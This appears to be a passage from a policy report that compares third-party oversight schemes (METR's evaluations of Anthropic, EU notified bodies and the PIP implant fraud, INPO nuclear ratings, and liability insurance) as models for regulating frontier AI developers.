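METR, which investigated the OpenAI incident, already relies on donations and accepts no compensation from developers, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which companies meter a model's use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them could disrupt more than one assessment.

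In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study ran from August 12 to October 29, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and included about 15 interviews. Anthropic paid no fee but gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

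METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If a second evaluator had estimated 1.3, that would not have shown that METR had done poor work.

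Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had removed material and explain where this affected its findings.

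Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was studying. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar argument and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

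Redactions on this scale can be avoided. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in a few places that it marks. The two assessments addressed different questions, so the difference in redactions doesn't show that Anthropic became more secretive.

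Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then recognize poor work, and developers would find it harder to hire a friendly evaluator without being caught. Redactions weaken this check. If a less scrupulous evaluator had written a report with most of its evidence missing, outsiders would have struggled to tell it from METR's.

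### Does dependence on access make METR lenient?

METR has publicly criticized Anthropic several times. In May 2026, it wrote of an earlier Anthropic risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). METR objected to a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Anthropic did not cut off access after this review. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced.

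In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review depended on access that no outsider could otherwise have had. Anthropic's public report in August had described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version, which METR could read, said the true figure was plausibly above 2. METR said publicly that the August report understated the speedup.

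This is good evidence that an evaluator can depend on a developer and still embarrass it, but weaker evidence that METR holds nothing back, because outsiders cannot count the criticisms it decided not to make. Anthropic also had reasons to tolerate criticism in 2026, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive had just called for outside evaluators inside every frontier developer. A developer under less scrutiny, or one that expected a finding to delay an important model, might behave differently.

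Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority over the company that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from assessments of Anthropic.

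Random assignment would do little about social ties if most people who can evaluate frontier models know each other. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would help, but they would also shrink an already small pool of evaluators. The objection about authority is easier to address. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR stays at Anthropic with the company's permission, and the company could decline individual requests for information during the 2026 assessment.

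### Assigning access as well as payment

An assignment system for AI would have to cover everything a developer can withhold from an auditor. Gujarat's factories controlled little besides the choice of auditor and the fee, but a frontier developer also controls the model, the staff who understand it and the computing power needed to test it. A law could require access, as the FRONTIER Act does for IVOs, and the central pool could buy the computing power. The pool would need much more money per audit than Gujarat's did, since OpenAI's free contribution to METR's investigation was worth about $400,000, more than 400 times the fee for a pollution audit in Gujarat.

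The government would also have to see the evidence withheld from the public. If METR had sent its full report to an agency, officials could have judged whether the hidden evidence supported the report's conclusions and asked a second evaluator to look at the same files. A developer could still keep trade secrets from its competitors if the agency could protect them.

Developers would object that they could no longer choose an evaluator they trusted with those secrets. A minimum security standard for the whole pool would partly address this, and each developer could have the right to reject one appointment without giving a reason. Allowing more rejections would let developers shop for a lenient evaluator again. Assignment also removes some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, because a regulator that found a cheaper or better test would not attract more clients. The supervisor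 could give such a regulator more assignments, but it would need to be able to recognize a better test.

An evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems, so rotating evaluators every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where starting with a new client is expensive. Three years might suit a frontier developer, with a different evaluator repeating some of the tests each year. Five frontier developers are too few for a randomized trial like Gujarat's, but a government could first try assigning evaluators to the companies that build products with these developers' models, since there are more of them.

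## European product certifiers: the power to withdraw a certificate

Before some products can go on sale in the European Union, the manufacturer has to hire a notified body, an outside organization that is usually a private company, to certify them. A notified body can stop a product's sales by withdrawing its certificate, but it then risks losing the manufacturer as a client. In the best-known failure of this system, a French company with a valid certificate filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years. French courts later ordered the company's certifier to compensate thousands of women.

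### How a notified body works

Since the 1980s, EU laws on many products have set only general safety requirements and left the technical details to European standards organizations. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* explains that the law presumes a product meets these requirements if it meets the relevant standard. Manufacturers put the letters CE on a product to show that it complies. They can do this without an outside check if the product is low-risk, but riskier products must be assessed by a notified body, an organization that a national government considers competent and has named to the European Commission.

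Under a 1993 directive on medical devices, notified bodies examined the manufacturer's quality system (its procedures for making and checking the product), reviewed the design file, and returned periodically to check whether the manufacturer still followed its procedures. The manufacturer hired the notified body under a contract and could choose one from another country.

Withdrawing a certificate is a severe penalty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sells €30 million of a device in the EU each year and pays its notified body €50,000 a year. Even a six-month suspension would cost the company €15 million in sales, equal to 300 years of fees. But the notified body loses its fees if the company closes or moves to another notified body, so withdrawal belongs near the bottom of the earlier table of penalties, with suspension and expulsion.

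### What TÜV Rheinland checked and missed

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company founded in 1991, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. To save money, PIP's managers began filling some of its implants with industrial gel instead of the approved medical gel. According to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), a criminal investigation found that this began in October 2002. PIP kept its purchases of industrial gel out of its business records and falsified invoices.

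TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed its approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. It also certified the implant's design in 2004 and 2009. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen count eight assessments at the factory between 1998 and 2008. TÜV announced every visit in advance, approved PIP each time and never physically inspected an implant.

The auditors could have discovered the fraud without opening an implant. They checked PIP's purchasing department, where the records showed that purchases of approved gel had fallen sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none but made about 20,000 implants, according to another Cour de cassation (2023) ruling from the same day. Auditors visited in November 2004 and left the certificate in place.

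An appeal court in Paris concluded that the auditors had repeatedly noted other serious weaknesses, in sterilization and in the way PIP handled complaints, but had played these down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. TÜV's French subsidiary, whose staff carried out or joined the audits, also managed the commercial relationship between PIP and the German company and set the German company's fee. The court found that the subsidiary had grown steadily closer to PIP.

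TÜV Rheinland is a global company, so PIP's fees were probably a very small share of its income. By the reasoning in the earlier examples, it should have been able to afford to lose PIP. But the subsidiary that dealt with PIP may have cared much more about the account than the parent company did. A regulator with hundreds of clients can still be lenient if the same staff inspect a client and manage its account.

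The French medical safety agency received information about possible problems in 2009. It inspected PIP on March 16 and 17, 2010 and found that many implants contained the wrong gel. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV suspended PIP's certificates later that month. PIP went into liquidation on March 30. The certifier used its strongest penalty only after a government agency had exposed the fraud, when it had little business from PIP left to lose.

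More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. PIP had used industrial gel in the implants at random, and a woman could find out whether hers contained it only by having them removed. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants were more likely to rupture early, so health authorities in France and some other countries recommended removing them as a precaution.

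TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it with a sophisticated fraud and that its job was to check procedures, not to test finished products. Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that French criminal courts recognized TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud. But the Paris court found that PIP had taken no particular care to hide its orders of industrial gel except during audits. The court had no doubt that a surprise visit in September 2006 would have uncovered the drums of gel, because the staff would have had no time to move them.

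### A duty to act on evidence but not to look for it

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. German judges asked the EU's highest court what the directive required of a notified body.

In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, which a German appeal court had denied. It left each country's law to determine whether a patient could claim compensation from a careless notified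 body.

Under this rule, a certifier could avoid difficult decisions by inspecting less thoroughly. Suppose one notified body cuts open a few implants and finds the wrong gel. It then has to act against its client and will probably lose the fees. Another announces its visits, checks only the written procedures and finds nothing, so it keeps both the client and a clean legal record. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen think announced inspections alone would be very unlikely to reveal a fraud like PIP's, and they point out that certification depends largely on companies being willing to follow the rules.

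Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. It could not conclude from the facts she had submitted that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud before she received her implants. The court therefore did not have to decide whether German law would let a patient sue a notified body that had broken its duties.

### What the French courts made TÜV pay

French courts applied the same EU ruling and reached the opposite result, mainly because they had evidence about PIP's gel purchases. It took them a long time:

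| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon | TÜV must pay about €3,000 to each of some 1,600 women |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence | TÜV did nothing wrong and owes nothing |
| 2018 | Cour de cassation | The 2015 ruling was wrong, and a Paris court must reconsider the case |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence | In a second case, TÜV is liable to 13,456 women |
| May 2021 | Paris | In the first case, TÜV is liable for harm from September 2006 onward |
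| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV neglected its duties, but a court in Lyon must reconsider parts of the rulings |

The second case began with more than 20,000 women. The court rejected the claims of 6,205 because their documents did not prove that they had the implant TÜV had certified, according to Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The other women each received €3,000, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). These provisional payments total about €40 million, and later awards could be higher. In 2023 the same court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

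The Cour de cassation sent parts of the rulings back because the appeal courts had contradicted themselves about dates. For example, the Paris judges had held TÜV responsible only from September 2006, although they had also found that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004. The Cour de cassation's reasoning favored one of PIP's distributors, which wanted compensation for an earlier period too. TÜV Rheinland noted that the Lyon court's judgments could also be appealed.

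*French PIP/TÜV decision*, by the law firm CMS, concludes that a notified body cannot always defend itself by blaming the manufacturer's fraud, since a court may decide that a thorough inspection would have exposed it. This risk of liability partly corrects the incentive not to look. TÜV lost because its auditors had checked records but failed to draw the conclusion they should have drawn from them.

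### How liability changes a regulator's choice

Compensation grows with the number of victims, while losing a license costs a regulator only its own income. Having to pay compensation therefore makes a large difference to a regulator with few clients. In the earlier example, punishing the regulator's only client cost it $20 million on average and its license was worth $40 million, so the chance of discovery had to exceed one in two. If discovery also meant paying victims $360 million, the regulator would have $400 million at stake, and the threshold would fall to one in twenty.

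But the regulator might not have $360 million. If it had only $60 million, it could lose at most $100 million, including its license, and the threshold would be one in five. Insurance would get more money to victims, but it would weaken the regulator's incentive to be strict unless the insurer charged lenient regulators more. The 1993 directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance.

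Victims also sue only after something has gone wrong. A regulator that ignored a skipped safety test would owe nothing if the model turned out harmless, so it might take that risk. The PIP payments came many years after the auditors' mistakes, when the people responsible may have left or retired. Even so, liability gives a regulator a reason to be strict that does not depend on the government's willingness to revoke its license. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for verifiers would largely remove that reason.

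Where victims can sue also matters. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen criticize the EU court for saying that notified bodies must protect patients but not giving those patients an EU-wide right to compensation. An AI model can harm people in many countries at once, and some of them might be able to claim compensation from its regulator while others harmed in the same way could not.

### Surprise visits and stricter approval

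In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit makers of medical devices without warning at least once every three years. It also tightened the approval of notified bodies by having experts from the Commission and other countries join the national authority in assessing them. The Medical Devices Regulation, which Parliament approved in 2017 and took full effect in 2021, made both changes part of the main law, though it requires a surprise visit only once every five years.

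During a surprise visit, the notified body must test a sample of the devices. For the riskiest devices, including breast implants, its regular checks must also, where appropriate, compare the quantity of materials the manufacturer bought with the number of devices it made. That comparison would have exposed PIP in 2004. A lead auditor should normally audit the same manufacturer for no more than three years in a row, which makes it harder to become as close to a client as TÜV's French staff did.

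A certifier that chose to make surprise visits might once have offended its clients and lost some to competitors. Every notified body now has to make them, so a manufacturer cannot avoid them by switching, but it can still look for a certifier that will interpret the results generously.

Such reforms are difficult to judge by counting withdrawn certificates. An increase could mean that certifiers have become stricter or that more manufacturers are cheating, and if the threat of withdrawal worked perfectly, there would be no withdrawals to count. A fall in the number of notified bodies would also be hard to interpret, because stricter approval might remove the worst ones but would make the rest harder to replace. A better test would be for a second organization to examine some of the same products without warning, as the engineering colleges did with Gujarat's factories.

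An AI regulator could compare materials with products, as product certifiers do. Suppose a developer says it trained one model last year, but its data center records show twice as much training as that model needed. The regulator would have reason to ask what else the developer had trained. The regulator could also question the public version of a model and compare its answers with those of the version the developer submitted for testing. If it used an ordinary customer account, the developer would not know when to prepare.

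### Which AI systems need a notified body

The EU's AI Act applies the same kind of certification to some AI systems. It labels certain uses "high-risk", but only a minority of these require a notified body. That minority includes products that already need one under other EU safety laws, such as many medical devices. The body that certifies the device also checks its AI.

The other group is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their developers need a notified body only if they do not fully apply official technical standards, or if no such standards exist. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place. Developers of high-risk systems for hiring, education or access to essential services assess themselves.

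None of these requirements applies yet, because amendments published in July 2026 postponed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They will now apply to stand-alone systems, including biometrics, from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply to AI in products covered by safety laws from August 2, 2028. A notified body will therefore not have to decide whether to withdraw one of the act's certificates for at least another year.

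### Withdrawing a certificate under the AI Act

The AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the developer it assesses, of the developer's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body's staff may not help design or sell such systems, or consult on them. But the developer still chooses and pays its notified body.

Certificates last up to four years for stand-alone systems and five for products. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it can set a deadline for the developer to fix the problem. If the developer misses the deadline, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, as is proportionate. A developer with a small problem can therefore keep selling while it makes repairs, and the notified body has a less drastic option than withdrawal. But the notified body also decides what deadline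 is appropriate and whether the repair is adequate, and it could be lenient on both to keep a client.

The act makes it harder to shop for a lenient certifier. A developer that applies to a notified body to assess a biometric system must declare that it has not made the same application to another one. Notified bodies must also tell each other when they refuse, suspend or withdraw approval of a developer's quality system. A developer could still talk informally to several notified bodies before applying, as bond issuers do with rating agencies.

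A notified body cannot fine a developer, but national authorities can, and they can also order an unsafe system off the market. The maximum fine for most violations of the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A developer that gives a notified body false information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of revenue. This would make it riskier to falsify records as PIP did.

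National authorities can also fine a notified body up to the same €15 million or 3% if it breaks its own obligations, so they can punish leniency without withdrawing the body's approval. If they do withdraw it, the certificates the body issued properly can stay valid for nine months, provided that an authority confirms the systems pose no risk and another notified body agrees to take responsibility for them. This would make withdrawing a lenient certifier's approval less disruptive.

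### General-purpose models answer to the Commission

The European Commission's AI Office, rather than notified bodies, oversees general-purpose AI models such as those OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Orrick notes that the 2026 amendments also gave the office a larger role in enforcing the rest of the act.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If necessary, it can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, that would be as much as $1.5 billion. Under the act's original timetable, the power to impose these fines began on August 2, 2026.

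The Commission does not need developers' fees, so the credibility of its penalties depends on whether it has enough skilled staff and is willing to remove a widely used model from the market.

A frontier developer could still need a notified body if it sold a high-risk product based on its model, such as a device that diagnoses disease. Losing the certificate would stop EU sales of the device but not of the model itself. If the device brought in 1% of the developer's revenue, the notified body could threaten at most that 1%.

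## Nuclear power: safety ratings that affect insurance premiums

US nuclear utilities pay the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and grade their plants. INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant, but a bad grade embarrasses the utility's chief executive in front of peers and can raise the utility's insurance premium. Some researchers want insurers to oversee AI developers as well, because an insurer that is too lenient loses its own money.

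### How the utilities set up INPO

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter federal rules. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, still licenses plants and enforces the law, while INPO holds them to higher standards that it writes with the industry.

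Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO since it began, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Members pay dues based on their number of sites and reactors. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, puts INPO's budget for fiscal 2010 at $99 million and the number of utilities at 26. An average utility therefore paid just under $4 million, or about 4% of the total. INPO could afford to lose one such member, but it could not easily defy all of them, because the directors who approve its budget are utility executives.

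At the time of the 2011 report, INPO sent a team of about 20 to inspect each site for two weeks every two years. A third of the team were permanent staff, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other plants for that one inspection, and none of them could work for the utility under review. INPO matches industry salaries, so it has had less trouble hiring experts than government agencies have.

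### Grades read out to other chief executives

INPO gives each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. In 2011, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and most of the others had a 3 or 4. Every autumn, INPO's president reads out every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants that got a 1, an honor that a former utility executive compared to an Academy Award.

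INPO does not publish its grades, which makes it easier to give a bad one. A utility will probably not lose customers or face a lawsuit over a grade the public never sees, so it has less reason to fight INPO over a bad one. Chief executives of other utilities may also offer to lend staff to the plant.

If a utility still does not improve, INPO's chief executive can go to the utility's chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, though it had never done so as of 2007.

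### What a bad grade does to the premium

Utilities insure their sites against accidental damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its customers. NEIL reads INPO's evaluations and charges less for plants with top grades. It also expects its customers to belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would soon discuss ending the utility's cover. The NRC requires reactor owners to insure their sites, so a utility could lose far more by leaving INPO than a newspaper loses by leaving IPSO.

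The premiums are fairly small. The South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, paid NEIL $4.785 million in 2014 for a main policy worth up to $1.5 billion. The plant sent the policy to the NRC with *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015). A bad grade that doubled the premium would have cost the owners an extra $5 million a year at most. A utility has much more to fear from losing its cover or having to close the plant.

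### Peach Bottom's sleeping operators

INPO's best-known case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where control room operators slept on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to the board of the Philadelphia Electric Company. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC. The table combines Pate's account with the NRC's later decisions.

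| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1985 | Inspects the plant and gives it a 5 | |
| June 1986 | | Criticizes the company's management |
| October 1986 | Inspects again and raises the grade to 4 | |
| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | Inspects again and lowers the grade to 5 | Rejects the company's claim that only the plant was at fault |
| January 1988 | Writes to the company's board | |
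| August 1988 | | Proposes fines for the company and 33 operators |
| April 1989 | | Allows the plant to restart |

*Changing Business as Usual* says INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate's letter does not support this. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers reported the operators' behavior to management, which did not fix it, and then went to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency received information about sleeping operators on March 24 and ordered the shutdown a week later.

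INPO had known for more than two years that the plant was badly run. It wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and gave the plant its lowest grade, a 5, but the plant kept running. In 1986 a 5 did not trigger a shutdown, as it was later supposed to. Philadelphia Electric had agreed in 1984 to let NEIL see INPO's reports, so the insurer could have known about the grade. Whatever premium NEIL charged, it was not enough to make the company fix the plant.

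INPO had more influence after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators and the plant's managers. In August 1987 Pate warned a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but its improvements were unlikely to last, because the leadership had not changed its approach. In a letter the following January, he called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held responsible. He also asked the chief executive to send copies to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

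Austin resigned in early February, and several other top executives eventually lost their jobs. INPO probably deserves much of the credit, since its letter went over the heads of the executives it criticized. But the company also could not reopen the plant without the NRC's approval, and the NRC had already rejected its explanation. Directors who read Pate's letter therefore knew that ignoring it could prolong a very expensive shutdown. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including new equipment and replacement electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC's fine was $1.25 million, the largest in its history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

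### Why utilities want their regulator to be strict

Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO was strict because badly run plants threatened every other utility. After Three Mile Island, utilities realized that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, made the same argument to Gallier in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), and said that the utility chief executives on INPO's board expect it to be demanding.

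Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless plant has an extra 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost each of the other 25 utilities $2 billion in closures and new rules. Its carelessness costs each of them $20 million a year on average, or $500 million in total. They would want INPO to punish the plant even if its owner then stopped paying $4 million in dues. Unlike the brokers in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, utilities want a strict regulator, because they would pay part of the cost of an accident.

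Laws and contracts impose some of this shared cost. The Price-Anderson Act requires all reactor owners to contribute if the public harm from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability coverage. The blogger Devanney argues that the utilities founded INPO after realizing that the act had made them one another's insurers. NEIL can also charge its members extra after large losses, up to ten times the annual premium, which would have been $47.85 million for South Texas. NEIL has never used this power, according to a credit rating announcement on Business Wire.

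But utilities have this motive only when an accident would damage the whole industry. They have less reason to punish a plant for harm that falls on its own workers or that nobody would notice.

### Does secrecy hide leniency?

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigor and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for its work. INPO and its members keep its reports confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with conditions at the plants. Place said in January 2026 that almost 70% of stations were in the category that needs the least attention from INPO. INPO wants to raise that share to 90% by 2030. If it succeeds, the public will struggle to tell whether the plants have improved or the standard has fallen.

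Other evidence suggests that the plants did improve. In the early 1980s, a typical US plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. INPO reported these figures itself, but a lenient inspector could not easily hide a plant that kept shutting down. INPO's share of the improvement is much harder to determine, since the NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island and utilities earn more when their plants run reliably.

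INPO shares some information with the government. It meets the NRC four times a year, tells it about serious problems at particular plants and encourages utilities to let NRC staff read their evaluations. If INPO finds a defect that the law requires a utility to report, it has to make sure the NRC hears about it.

In March 2026, the NRC voted for changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut its basic inspection hours by 38% (NRC, *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, its chairman, Ho Nieh, who once worked at INPO, had cited the plants' performance and INPO's work as reasons to be confident about changing the agency's oversight (NRC, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026).

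This may be reasonable for plants with a good record, but Peach Bottom shows how much INPO relied on the NRC. The 2011 report also describes what happened when electric utilities policed their own storage of coal ash, a toxic waste, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

### How an insurer earns money by punishing

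The AI Frontiers essay proposes mandatory liability insurance. Developers would still pay whoever assesses them, but an insurer could earn more by being strict.

Suppose an insurer promises to pay $1 billion if a developer's model causes a disaster. The chance of a disaster is 1% a year, so the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year on average. It charges $12 million, which leaves $2 million for its costs and profit. It then discovers that the developer has stopped running a safety test and that the chance of a disaster is now 3%. To keep the same $2 million, it has to raise the premium to $32 million.

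| What the insurer does | Yearly premium | Expected claims | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the skipped test | $12 million | $30 million | Loses $18 million |
| Raises the premium and keeps the developer | $32 million | $30 million | Gains $2 million |
| Raises the premium and loses the developer | None | None | Gains nothing |

The higher premium costs the developer an extra $20 million a year, which goes to the insurer. Even if the developer were certain to leave, the insurer would be $18 million better off raising the premium than ignoring the skipped test. An auditor that lost the developer by being strict would lose its fee and gain nothing to offset it.

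In an earlier example, a developer earned an extra $30 million by skipping a safety test. Paying an extra $20 million a year in premiums for two years would cancel that gain if the developer were sure the insurer would find out.

However, the insurer must have enough money to pay. If it had only $100 million, it would expect to pay $3 million a year after the developer dropped the test, and it would gain $9 million a year by ignoring the problem. Insurance law normally prevents this by making insurers hold reserves. An insurer's managers may also be too optimistic, because 97 years in 100 would pass without a claim and the low premium would seem profitable.

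Insurance can also make developers more careless because someone else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by making clients pay part of each loss, inspecting their operations, and refusing to cover losses caused by gross negligence. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the carelessness it causes. Trout thinks they could in frontier AI, where developers are racing each other and could not pay for a very large disaster anyway. Trout works for a company that helps insurers cover AI, but the company did not fund the research.

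### Disasters too large for an insurer

An insurer cares only about the damage it has to pay for. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. On average, it prevents $100 million in damage a year, so it is well worth having. But an insurer whose payout is capped at $1 billion saves only $1 million a year and has no financial reason to insist on it.

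Losses in the tens of billions of dollars are realistic. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) estimates that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion worldwide and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, no private insurer could pay for more than a tiny part of the harm.

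*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that nuclear law covers accident losses by combining compulsory private insurance, money from the whole industry and a government backstop. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, similarly expects the government to cover AI risks that are strictly uninsurable, and does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation. But if the government covers the largest losses for free, developers and their insurers have no financial reason to prevent them. To give them a reason, the government would have to charge for the cover or impose its own safety rules.

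### Setting a price without past disasters

Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. Trout considers this a weak objection because every new risk starts without data, and because testers can attack an AI model at little expense, whereas nobody can deliberately stress a working reactor in the same way. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had put the rate at one per 20,000 years.

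This impressive result may be hard to repeat for AI, because reactors stay in one place and use a small number of known designs, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. Insurers had more trouble with cyberattacks, where the technology also changes quickly. For years they relied on long questionnaires that clients filled in themselves, and they have only recently begun to scan clients' systems continuously. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also raises the problem that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident".

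Trout argues that even crude premiums, based on a developer's size and how widely people use its models, would at least discourage reckless expansion. But such a premium works like a tax, and if a developer pays the same whether or not it runs a safety test, the premium does not penalize it for skipping the test.

### Developers that look for a cheaper insurer

Competition is a problem for insurers too. In the example, a developer facing a $32 million premium could go to a rival insurer that had not noticed the skipped test and offered coverage for $12 million. The rival would lose money on average at that price, but might not know it. Some insurers have also deliberately charged too little to win customers, and critics of regulation by insurance cite this as evidence against it.

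Trout would avoid the problem by having a single specialized insurer cover the few leading developers for catastrophes. The insurer would preferably be a mutual like NEIL, which the developers would own together without any of them controlling its board. With one insurer, a developer could not shop for a lower premium. But the developers might agree to keep premiums low, and antitrust law would prevent the mutual from arbitrarily refusing to cover one of them. Trout suggests that if developers did not set up a mutual, the government could require insurers to cover them through a joint company, which would probably charge more.

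The largest developers could also escape the penalty of higher premiums by using captives, which are insurance companies that they own. Google and Microsoft already insure some of their risks this way. A higher premium from a captive doesn't punish the developer, because the money stays within the group. Trout would therefore not let developers use captives to meet an insurance requirement.

### When insurers refuse to cover AI

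By January 2026, some insurers had begun to exclude AI from their policies, and OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy as much cover as they needed. A law that required cover nobody would sell would effectively ban frontier AI. To avoid that, a government would have to lower the requirement or provide the insurance itself, and developers would probably expect it to do so.

After insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of September 11, 2001, they quickly limited their terrorism cover or left the market. Construction projects stalled because banks would not lend without insurance, so the US government subsidized cover. Nuclear utilities avoided depending entirely on outside insurers by also insuring each other.

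Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Their main evidence comes from cyber insurance. After some attacks, insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, so that nobody could use the findings in court. This may save the insurer money, but it keeps the client from learning how to prevent the next attack.

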